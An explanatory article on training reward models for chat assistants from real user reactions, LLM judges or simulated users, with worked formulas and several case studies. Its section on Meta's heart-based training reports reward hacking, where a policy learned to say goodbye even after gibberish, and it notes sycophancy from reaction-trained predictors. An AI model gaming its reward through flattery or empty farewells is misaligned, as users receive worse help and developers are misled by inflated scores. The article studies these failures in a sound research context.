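# Training Reward Models on Real User Data, LLM Judges or Simulated Users

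## What a reward model of user satisfaction is and where its training signal comes from

A reward model of user satisfaction takes a conversation and an assistant's response and returns a number estimating how much the user approves of the response. Companies use these numbers to train chat assistants and agents. The reward model is itself trained on records of approval, which can come from paid annotators, the reactions of ordinary users, or language models standing in for either. Researchers disagree about which source to rely on, and some doubt that approval is the right thing to estimate.

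### Post-training and the reward model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue a document, but it does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is everything developers do after this stage to make the model give usable answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model without post-training names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. A model with post-training names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

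Post-training for user satisfaction is a loop. The model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a batch of prompts, and a scorer rates them. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the adjusted policy writes the next batch. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran about 10,000 of these steps with a batch size of 128, or more than a million examples in a day or two. People cannot rate responses that quickly, so the scorer has to be a model.

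The standard scorer learns from annotators. Each annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Developers then take a language model, fit it with an output layer that yields a single number r for each response, and train it to reproduce the annotators' choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

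Suppose response A scores 2 and response B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73 percent chance that an annotator prefers A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. This is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. The larger penalty makes training shift the two scores more.

Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 percent, because the formula uses only the difference between them. A raw score therefore has no natural zero, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure of value. This matters for satisfaction because a user who presses a heart or complains is reacting to one response, not comparing two, so a scorer that learns from users often needs a different training objective. Han and colleagues trained a yes-or-no classifier,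 while *WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used ordinal regression, which predicts where a response falls on an ordered scale of satisfaction.

Developers can turn scores into a better policy in several ways:

- In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, either to show to the user or to train on. Han and colleagues used N = 4.
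- Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, with no need for a separate reward model. A reward model can still choose the pairs, as when Peng and colleagues sampled eight responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response with others to the same prompt: it subtracts the group's mean reward, divides by the standard deviation, and makes above-average responses more likely.

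Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the resulting objective as a balance between expected reward and distance from the starting model. Developers use the penalty because the score is only a proxy, and a policy optimized hard enough can raise it without giving better responses, a failure called reward hacking.

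### One conversation, several records

A nurse pastes a long cover letter into a chat assistant and asks for a shorter one. The assistant returns a fluent letter half as long, but it omits the nurse's state licence, which the job advertisement requires. The nurse replies that the licence was the one thing the hospital asked for.

A paid annotator might receive the nurse's request with two candidate letters and a set of guidelines. The annotator chooses one letter over the other, and that preference becomes the training record. Having never seen the job advertisement, the annotator may well prefer a smoother letter that doesn't mention the licence.

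Han and colleagues used the Love Reaction in the Meta AI chatbot, a heart that users leave by pressing and holding on a message. They labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not. The nurse leaves no heart, so the letter gets a 0. We learn almost nothing about the letter from this label, because users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages and nearly every good response also gets a 0. A thumbs-down would have been more informative, but the nurse didn't press it. To have enough positive examples to learn from, the team built a dataset of a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 percent.

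The nurse's complaint can serve as a record if someone goes back to the log and interprets it. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) assumes that every user message after the first may contain feedback on the response just before it, and uses a classifier to label each one as positive, negative or no feedback. Peng and colleagues used a finer scale, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The nurse's message would count as an error correction, one step above explicit rejection.

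An LLM judge receives the request and the shortened letter, along with instructions to weigh qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, and returns a score or a preference. Its input includes the long letter, so it could notice that the licence is missing. But shortening a letter means leaving something out, and nothing in the request indicates that the licence had to stay. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) deliberately created faults of this kind by having a model delete an essential detail from a good answer and smooth over the gap. An LLM judge shown both versions side by side preferred the intact one in 98.7 percent of cases, but in live use there is seldom an intact answer for comparison.

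A simulated user is a language model that plays the user, in this case the nurse. It writes the next message and may also give a rating. Whether it complains depends largely on the description the developer gave it. If the description includes the hospital's requirement, the simulated nurse can object to every faulty draft, even thousands of them, at little cost. If the developer left the requirement out, the simulated nurse will probably just say thank you.

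### Three choices that are easy to confuse

A developer has to decide who or what writes the user's turns, what scores the response, and what data the scorer learns from. Real people can be involved in any one of these and left out of the others, but debates about "real" and "synthetic" data tend to treat all three as one decision.

Peng and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, so the reactions it learned from came from real users. A language model labeled those reactions. They then trained a policy on 20,000 prompts from an instruction dataset, not from the logs, and another language model judged the results on two of their benchmarks. They compared their reward model with a conventional one on the same prompts, which tested the scorer and its data but not whether real users need to write the prompts.

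*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) varied the source of the conversations but kept the scoring method the same. One experiment used 14,000 logged conversations with real users for training, and another used conversations with simulated users who had distinct preferences. In both, the policy rated its own words in light of the user's next message.

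| Work | Who writes the user's turns in policy training | What scores the response | What the scorer learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Meta AI users, for the part of training that targets hearts | A reward model of Love Reactions, alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety | Users' hearts; annotators' choices for the other two |
| Peng and colleagues | An instruction dataset | A log-trained reward model | Users' follow-up messages, as labelled by an LLM |
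| Kleine Buening and colleagues, general training | WildChat users | The policy itself, given the next message | No separate training |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues, personalisation | Simulated users | The policy itself, given the next message | No separate training |

A result in favour of "real user data" therefore usually supports using it for only one of these purposes, and readers have to check the study's design to find out which.

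### Scoring before and after the user's next message

An LLM can score a response alone, as a judge does, or label it after reading what the user wrote next. Both outputs may be called satisfaction scores, but only the label uses evidence from the user's next message.

Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an interaction as a triple (x, y, o), where x is the conversation so far, y is the model's response, and o is the user's next message. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The model answers yes but adds a superfluous clause, and the user objects. The method then computes how much the log-probability of each word in the original response changes when the objection is added to the input. The superfluous words become less likely, so training lowers their probability.

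In that example the request already contained the instruction, so an attentive judge could have caught the fault without the follow-up message. The nurse's licence is a harder case because the decisive fact first appeared in the complaint. A follow-up message can point out a fault that the judge could already have found, or add information that even a careful judge could not have inferred.

Some of this extra information can be measured. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a model to repair answers they had deliberately damaged. It fixed the planted fault 86.3 percent of the time without feedback and 95.6 percent of the time with feedback that explained the fix. On a smaller sample, it fixed the fault 89.7 percent of the time when told only that something was wrong. A model wrote the feedback in these trials, so they show how much a clear complaint helps but don't measure how clearly users complain.

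Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, where they predicted how users would rate the AI-written summaries above web search results. They distinguish a score f(q, a), which depends on the query and the answer, from f(q, a, B, C), which adds the user's later behaviour (B), such as clicks, time on screen and the next query, and the documents involved (C). In a study with 31 participants and 554 queries, the best predictor without behaviour reached a correlation of 0.33 with users' own ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their method, which used behaviour and the same underlying language model, reached 0.41. It also used a more structured prompt, so behaviour may not explain the whole improvement. On a larger set of commercial logs the figures were 0.37 and 0.46, but there they had trained their method on users'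 ratings and left the LLM judges untrained.

User behaviour needs interpreting. A user who spends more than 30 seconds on a linked page may have found the summary inadequate, or interesting enough to read further. In the 31-person study, a simple rule based on reading time reached a correlation of only 0.20, lower than that of the better judges that had no behavioural data.

LLM judges also lack information about the particular user. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared several evaluators with the ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 assistant turns in planning tasks. None of the evaluators used the user's next message. A generic LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.19 with the users' ratings. The correlation was 0.33 for predictions based on the nearest rating in the same user's history, and 0.36 for a judge given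 a summary of the user's past ratings. This suggests that a good part of what the generic judge missed depended on the individual user.

Some studies mix the two positions. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) used a language model's 1-to-5 score of each response as a measure of human satisfaction, then checked the scores with a manual review that drew on thanks and complaints in the user's next message. The scores and the review agreed in over 87 percent of cases. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) also used evidence from later in the conversation, counting a later apology from the assistant as a sign that the developer was unhappy. The labelling prompt of Peng and colleagues mixes the positions less visibly. When the user's message is unclear, it lets the labelling model raise or lower the label based on the quality of the response. Some of what looks like user feedback in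 their data may therefore be a judge's opinion.

When the policy writes a new response during training, no user has replied to it yet, so a reward model has to score it without a next message. Peng and colleagues address this in two stages. A language model first labels old responses with the help of the users' follow-up messages, and the reward model then learns to predict those labels from the conversation and the response alone. The reward model may learn general patterns this way, such as that people dislike having their qualifications dropped from a cover letter, but it cannot learn facts specific to one user, such as what a hospital asked of a particular nurse. A simulated user can also reply to a response that no person has seen, but its reply provides no new information from a real person.

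### Satisfaction, correctness, engagement and benefit

Satisfaction is the user's own approval of a response or conversation, and a user can approve of a faulty response that leaves them worse off. Suppose a model writes a job application letter for a nurse and leaves out the nurse's licence. The nurse doesn't notice, presses the heart button to show approval and sends the letter, and the hospital rejects the application because of the omission.

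Users can be satisfied with an incorrect response and dissatisfied with a correct one. In the commercial search logs of the AI-summary study, users' ratings had a correlation of 0.32 with an automatic measure of whether the answer addressed the query, but only 0.03 with a measure of whether the sources supported the answer. Noise in these measures may explain part of the gap, but users also rarely mark down an error they cannot see. Users also seldom give a heart reaction to a refusal, and Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

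Engagement describes users' behaviour, such as how long they stay, how much they write and whether they return. It can accompany satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that users who left hearts were more likely to be active in the second week after first using the product, even after adjusting for how heavily they used it on the first day. But by most measures, engagement also rises when a nurse needs three more messages to get the licence back into the letter. In a trial of AI help with gratitude writing, *Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) found that engagement was more consistently associated with people's experience of the interface than with changes in their well-being.

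Benefit is the effect of the exchange on the user's life, and it may take weeks to show. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give reduced regret, progress toward goals and more accurate beliefs as examples. They accept that approval works well as a target when users can judge success immediately, as with working code. They are concerned about advice on relationships and hard decisions, where what a person wants to hear often differs from what serves them best.

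### Four views

Supporters of real user data argue that only the person who asked knows what they wanted, so the reward model should learn from users' reactions and follow-up messages. Supporters of LLM judges argue that a capable model with good instructions can already recognise a response that users will value, at lower cost and before any user sees a bad one. Supporters of simulated users argue that a language model can imitate users well enough to supply new conversations and reactions on demand. Critics of user satisfaction as a target argue that approval, however accurately predicted, is the wrong thing to maximise when it conflicts with the user's longer-term good.

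## The case for learning from real users

Han and colleagues object that training on annotators' choices optimises "proxy preferences defined by researchers", because annotators apply a company's guidelines rather than users' own goals and values. Advocates of user data also argue that a company must deploy a model to learn what people ask and how they react to the answers.

### How far annotators differ from users

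Search engineers met this problem before chatbot developers did. They need labels that record whether a web page suits a query, and *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) treats the person who typed the query as the authority. If someone types a company's name to reach its website, annotators may mistake this for a request for information and favour articles about the company. Hiring more annotators with the same misunderstanding makes the labels more consistent but no more accurate. The usual remedy is to give annotators more instruction. Google's guidelines for its search raters, for example, are over 170 pages long.

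*Online vs Offline* (Svikhnushina and Pu, 2024) compared participants' ratings of 1,920 dialogues with four chatbots to ratings from three outsiders who read each transcript. The outsiders' scores had a correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' own. Averaging the scores for each chatbot raised the correlation to 0.97. Annotators may therefore be good enough to compare whole chatbots but poor at judging a particular exchange, which is what a reward model has to learn.

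Some of that shortfall is noise, because the outsiders barely agreed with each other. Using more of them per dialogue would have given a steadier average. The participants were also crowd workers acting out assigned emotional situations, so they only roughly represent real users.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with newer models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. One participant told the system about an upcoming move out west and rated the conversation 1 out of 5, while three outsiders gave it an average of 3.67. Across the dataset, participants preferred conversations in which they felt the system's style resembled their own, with correlations of 0.75 for emotional conversations and 0.67 for factual ones. Outsiders' ratings of the same resemblance correlated only weakly with participants' preferences. The two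 strong correlations are probably somewhat inflated, since each participant gave both ratings on one questionnaire and a generally pleased person tends to score everything high.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) reports that outside annotators' satisfaction labels matched users' own more closely for single turns than for whole sessions. The annotators still missed some dissatisfaction, for instance with impolite or out-of-date answers.

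A complaint can also reveal a preference that the request left out, as with the nurse's licence. Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked a language model which ones would apply to anyone asking the same question. The model judged that 47.9 percent would. The rest included cases like a user asking for a pasta recipe and later saying that it should be vegan.

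Evidence on what people ask is more mixed. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the variety of requests in WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, with that in two annotated datasets. It measured variety as the average distance between numerical representations of the requests. WildChat scored 0.865, well above one annotated dataset at 0.751 but only slightly above the other at 0.848. *Copilot Arena* (2025) gathered programmers' preferences between models during their own work. These preferences changed little from one programming language to another but drastically between kinds of task, so a developer who misjudges the mix of tasks may still train for the wrong preferences.

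Users are also cheaper than full-time annotators. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users two answers and asking which they prefer, but warns that they have no incentive or obligation to choose consistently.

A developer can accept all this and still not train on user data at scale. For Microsoft's Bing search engine, Thomas and colleagues used labels from real searchers to select a prompt for GPT-4, which then did the labelling at scale. GPT-4's labels were 28 percent more accurate than those of typical crowd workers, while labels from Microsoft's own employees were 24 percent more accurate.

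### Why Meta chose the heart

Han and colleagues trained the Meta AI chatbot on users' reactions. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction.

They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome change with each factor, to measure the link between first-day reactions and activity in the second week. The team chose hearts, for which a rise of ten percentage points in the share of messages with that reaction was associated with 8 percent higher odds of returning. The same rise was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down.

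These effects are small. If 30 percent of users normally return, raising the odds of returning by 8 percent brings the return rate to about 32 percent. A ten-point rise is also very large when users put hearts on only 0.1 percent of messages. The regression cannot show that earning more hearts brings people back, since cheerful or enthusiastic users may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

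### Predicting a heart

Of the million training examples, 100,000 had hearts, compared with about 1,000 in a random million messages. Each example included up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The team replaced the output layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with a classifier and trained the model to estimate the probability of a heart.

Raising the share of hearts to 10 percent changes what that probability means. The training set has 9 messages without a heart for every message with one, while production has 999. If the team reached 10 percent by dropping messages without hearts at random, it kept one in 111 of them. The conversion is then:

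odds in production = odds in training ÷ 111

A score of 0.5 means even odds, which become 1 to 111 in production, or a probability of about 0.9 percent. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 9 to 111, or 7.5 percent. The conversion doesn't change the ranking of the responses, which is all the team needed to pick the best of four. But it could in principle change which of two chatbots has the higher average, because a difference between two high scores is larger after conversion than an equal difference between two low ones.

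Another worry was that hearts don't compare two answers to the same prompt. Such a comparison would help a reward model separate the quality of the answer from everything else in the conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this matters on a public dataset of annotators' paired choices. They randomly discarded one answer from each pair, labelled the other by whether the annotators had preferred it, and trained a classifier on the result. The classifier was 3 percent less accurate than a standard reward model at choosing between paired answers, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 examples. This suggests that unpaired labels can work nearly as well as pairs, but it is weaker evidence about hearts, because every label in the test still came from a direct comparison, whereas a user may give a heart in gratitude for an earlier answer.

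The finished classifier was fairly good at telling responses with a heart from those without one. Given one of each from later conversations, it scored the response with the heart higher about 85 percent of the time. Its scores had a correlation of only 0.10 with response length, so it did not simply favour long responses.

The team then tested the classifier on ten earlier versions of the chatbot by scoring their responses to the same 10,000 prompts. They compared each version's average score with the change in heart rate that Meta had observed in a live A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, and even the low end is a strong correlation.

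The result means Meta can predict, before releasing a new version, whether it will attract more hearts. That is useful, but hearts are only one signal. A version that satisfied people in ways that don't prompt a heart would not gain in predicted or actual hearts. Han and colleagues warn that the score mainly captures positive tone, and that slower signals such as retention are much harder to predict. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions directly for hearts, so the test could not show whether the prediction would hold once a policy was trained to raise the score.

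### Training for hearts

The team next trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, combining the heart classifier with the separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. All three versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. Meta then randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

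| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart classifier | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

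The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The classifier's average score had risen by 18 percent for the moderate version and 33 percent for the aggressive one, so it ranked the versions correctly but overestimated both gains.

The gain for the aggressive version is well established, with the team's 95 percent interval running from 187 to 374 extra hearts per million prompts. For the moderate version it runs from 7 to 187. The true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta randomised users, and one user can leave many hearts. Allowing for this, the moderate version's interval might include zero.

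The team reports that helpfulness fell by 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The differences between scores are easier to interpret. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 mean that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 52 and 56 percent of the time, so the loss is real but smaller than "16 percent" suggests.

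Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both versions trained for hearts also tended to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, because people often leave one as they finish, and the policy learned to produce these farewells. In one conversation with the aggressive version, a user typed gibberish several times and got a warm goodbye after each message. This is reward hacking, because a goodbye raises the predicted chance of a heart whether or not the user has finished.

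Both versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Some users will have liked this, but it is a drawback when a request is unclear. Asking what the hospital required might have saved the nurse's cover letter.

Han and colleagues also found that the heart classifier was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and concluded that it was likely to be useful only for tone and style. The experiment therefore supports part of the original argument. Users' reactions contained information that the annotator-trained reward had not captured, mostly about how the chatbot sounded, and training on it changed what users did.

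The team suggests, but did not test, rewarding a predicted heart only when the helpfulness score is also high. This would let the model say goodbye when the user expects it.

### A later project at Meta kept annotators in charge

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project that built chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user reactions, including hearts, thumbs-up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes, but decided the predictors were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

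Their reasons help explain what Han and colleagues saw. Users often ignore a clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a predictor learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, among thanks and good wishes, which trains the predictor to favour flattery. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy in ChatGPT that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The share of positive reactions varies between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor can score well by recognising the topic. It can also rely on the user's mood in earlier turns and give too little weight to the latest response.

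The project's main reward came from trained annotators, and many of the conversations they judged came from the live product. The team used its predictors of thumbs-up and continued conversation only as extra scores when selecting responses to train on. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, with active users engaging up to 19.4 percent more. This is better evidence for collecting conversations from real users than for scoring responses by users' reactions.

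Social chat may be a particularly hard case. In coding, a user's reaction is closer to a judgment of the work, and the maker of the coding tool Cursor trains on live signals such as whether programmers accept a suggestion.

### Learning from corrections

Users who correct a response can explain what to change, whereas a heart reaction shows only approval. Corrections are also far more common than praise. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat and found that 26.5 percent were renewed attempts at the same task with some feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn, renewed attempts with feedback made up 83 percent of user messages.

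The category is broad. It includes a user who asked for a 2,000-word essay and then objected to the answer's length, and another who asked what wearing a hood means in a fictional world and then how its social classes see the custom. The second user's follow-up may be curiosity rather than a complaint.

Where Peng and colleagues reduce follow-up messages to satisfaction labels, Jin and colleagues use their content to produce a better answer. Their approach, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), has two versions. The version they call user-guided rewrites works as follows:

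1. A language model reads a user's past messages and lists up to five points about how that person likes the assistant to respond. This list is the user's persona.
2. When a message contains feedback, the model revises its previous response accordingly.
3. An existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scores the original and the revision with the persona in view. The team discards revisions that score lower than the original, then applies further filters for quality.
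4. Direct preference optimization trains the policy to favour the revision over the original, given the conversation and the persona.

In the essay example, the revision would be a longer essay, and the policy would learn to prefer it to the short one for that user.

Many requests have no feedback after them, so the team used user-based rewards for these. The policy writes 64 responses to a request, Athene-RM-8B scores each one in light of the user's persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a training pair. If a user's history shows a preference for statistics, for example, responses that include them should score higher. The request and the history come from a real person, but no person reacts to any of the 64 responses. Athene-RM-8B receives the persona as input but was not trained on data from these users.

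The personas are meant to capture real differences between users. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 50 percent preferred expansive responses, 36 percent preferred concise ones, and the rest showed no clear preference. A reward model that learned only the more common preference would serve users who prefer concise responses badly.

One weakness of the data is that a user's correction will sometimes not fit the response being revised. WildChat's responses came from ChatGPT, and the team did not want to train on them, so they kept the users' messages and had a small Llama model write new responses. The user was therefore correcting ChatGPT's response, but the policy learned from a revision of Llama's. The correction can still fit if both responses share a fault, such as an essay that is too short.

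### Who judged the results

For the main test, the team set aside the last five conversations of each of 100 WildChat users. A language model, OpenAI's o3, then compared each new response with ChatGPT's original and judged which one the user would prefer, using a persona drawn from the user's earlier conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that each tested model won, first when it was given only the conversation and then when it was also given a persona.

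| Training of the Llama model | Conversation only | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Responses rewritten without the user's feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Rewards without a persona | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| User-based rewards | 51.3% | 52.5% |

User-guided rewrites raised the win rate by 19.5 points when the model saw only the conversation, while rewriting without the user's feedback raised it by 13.8 points. The feedback therefore accounts for 5.7 points, less than a third of the gain. By the same reasoning, adding the persona to the reward contributed 3.4 points. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of both methods somewhat, because o3 checked responses against a persona produced with the same prompt as the personas used in training.

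Ten human participants each compared 50 pairs of responses, and they preferred the two RLHI models to the untrained Llama model in 72.6 and 74.0 percent of cases. This confirms that training improved the model. But the participants were not the WildChat users whose conversations they read, and part of the case for user data is that outsiders' judgement is unreliable. The participants also did not compare RLHI with the versions trained without feedback or personas, so the human evaluation does not show that the user information caused the improvement.

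On general benchmarks, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the user information made little difference. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the model trained with user-based rewards won 77.9 percent of comparisons after an adjustment for length, and the model trained the same way without personas won 77.0 percent. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, the scores were 64.3 and 64.4. This is unsurprising, since those prompts come without a user history.

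The gain in reasoning is easier to verify because the problems have correct answers. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent. However, the users in this experiment were simulated. The team took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems, in which people had already marked the mistakes, and generated comments pointing to the first wrong step. The result shows that a policy can learn from brief comments on where it went wrong, but the experiment did not test how often real users would find the mistake.

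The method also depends heavily on its filters. User-guided rewrites gained 23.4 points on the WildChat test with the filters, but only 2.5 without them. Most of the raw corrections were evidently too noisy to help until a reward model trained elsewhere had filtered them. Variety among users also mattered, since training on data from 1,268 people worked better than training on a similar amount from ten.

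There is some reason to think o3 undervalued the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used models to revise responses that real users had complained about. A large model resolved the complaint in 89 percent of cases with the feedback and 70 percent without it, and a small model did so in 53 and 26 percent. A stronger model then compared the two responses in the cases where only the one written with feedback had resolved the complaint. It chose that response in only 34 percent of cases for the large model and 54 percent for the small one. If o3 made similar errors, feedback could contribute more than 5.7 points in RLHI. But a language model also judged whether each complaint had been resolved, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only modestly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement).

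## The case for LLM judges

Methods that learn from users' messages already use language models to interpret those messages. Supporters of LLM judges have a language model score the response directly, without waiting for a user to react.

The most practical argument for LLM judges is that they can label every message, including responses that no user has seen, whereas users react to only a small share. A reward model trained on user logs can also score new responses, but it has to generalise from the few that drew a reaction.

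A judge can also assess qualities that Meta's heart classifier scored poorly, such as factual accuracy and whether a refusal is appropriate. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, describes a judge that checks a response sentence by sentence for factual claims unsupported by the conversation or its documents. Moonshot used this judge as a reward model.

Developers can read and edit a judge's criteria. *AMARIS* (2026), a system for revising criteria during training, includes a sample list that gives 1 point for acknowledging the user's premise, subtracts 2 for sycophancy and gives 3 for refusing a harmful instruction. If responses grow too long, the system might propose subtracting a point for any response that runs past three paragraphs when the user didn't ask for that length. Meta's heart classifier had no such list, so developers could not simply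 edit out its preference for goodbyes.

LLM judges don't need private data either. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had logs of real conversations with their public demo but could not release them for confidentiality reasons. For *AlpacaFarm*, they assembled 805 similar instructions from public datasets and had language models judge the answers. A developer with no product, and so no logs, could do the same.

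A developer could add a written rule that a shortened job application must keep every licence and qualification. This would catch the fault in the nurse's cover letter for every nurse, before anyone sent a letter. But someone has to think of the rule first, and users' complaints are one place to find it.

### Turning a judgement into a reward

The simplest method is to ask for a score. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, prompted a language model to rate a response from 1 to 10. Before a model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each number it could write. The team used these probabilities to calculate an expected score:

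s = Σ i × P(i), for i from 1 to 10

Suppose the judge puts a probability of 0.2 on a score of 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. The expected score is 0.2 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.1.

A second response might get probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 on the same scores. Its most likely score is also 7, but its expected score is 6.9. If the judge gave only its most likely whole-number score, the two responses would tie, and GRPO would have no difference to learn from. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used expected scores on a scale from 0 to 9 to get these finer distinctions.

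The finer scale has a drawback. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so if these two responses made up the whole group, their adjusted rewards would be +1 and −1, the same as if they had scored 9 and 5. A difference of 0.2 that is only noise in the judge can therefore affect training as much as a large difference in quality.

A judge can instead compare two responses. Lee and colleagues asked the judge which was better and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". Because the order of the responses affected the result, they asked once in each order and averaged the probabilities. If the judge gives response A a 70 percent chance of being better when it comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, the label is 60 percent for A.

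Comparing responses in pairs takes more computation than scoring them individually. Scoring eight responses takes eight calls to the judge, but comparing every pair takes 28, or 56 if each pair is compared in both orders. Liu and colleagues mainly used scores for this reason.

A rubric splits the assessment into separate criteria. Some rubrics are checklists of yes-or-no questions. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, a judge marks each criterion from 0 to 4. Dividing by 4 gives a score s between 0 and 1, and each criterion has a weight w for its importance:

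rubric reward = Σ(w × s) / Σw

A rubric for the nurse's letter might give a weight of 3 to keeping the licence, 2 to halving the length and 1 to fluency. The faulty letter fails the first criterion and fully meets the others, so its reward is (3 × 0 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / 6 = 0.5. A letter that also keeps the licence gets 1. If the rubric left out the first criterion, both letters would get 1.

Developers often combine a rubric with other rewards. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric makes up half of the total reward, format and citation quality 20 percent each, and use of the search tool the remaining 10 percent.

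Running a large judge on every response takes a lot of compute, so a developer can have it label a dataset once and train a smaller reward model to reproduce the labels, which is called distillation. The labels can include the judge's uncertainty. If the judge gives response A a 60 percent chance of being better than response B, the Bradley–Terry formula trains the reward model to score A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An annotator's all-or-nothing choice sets no limit on this gap, so training on it keeps pushing the scores apart.

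A distilled reward model can go out of date as training changes the policy, because it learned from the policy's earlier responses. Lee and colleagues avoided this by having the judge score responses directly during training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from the distilled version 60 percent of the time, with same-size judges. The direct method can require a lot of hardware. Liu and colleagues used judges that reason in writing before scoring, and ran them on 32 processors, alongside 32 for training the policy, for up to 120 hours.

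### From written principles to simulated annotators

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without any human labels of harm. They wrote roughly ten principles and used them in two stages. In the first, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The team then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses according to a principle, and the team trained a reward model on its choices. They also included human labels for helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced human feedback only for harm.

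Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels of harm, but they judged by a different standard from the people who had produced those labels. The labelers had rewarded evasive answers, while the crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The result therefore doesn't show that a model applies a given standard better than people do. It does support the argument for written criteria, because once the developers had decided that evasiveness was a fault, they could change the principles instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

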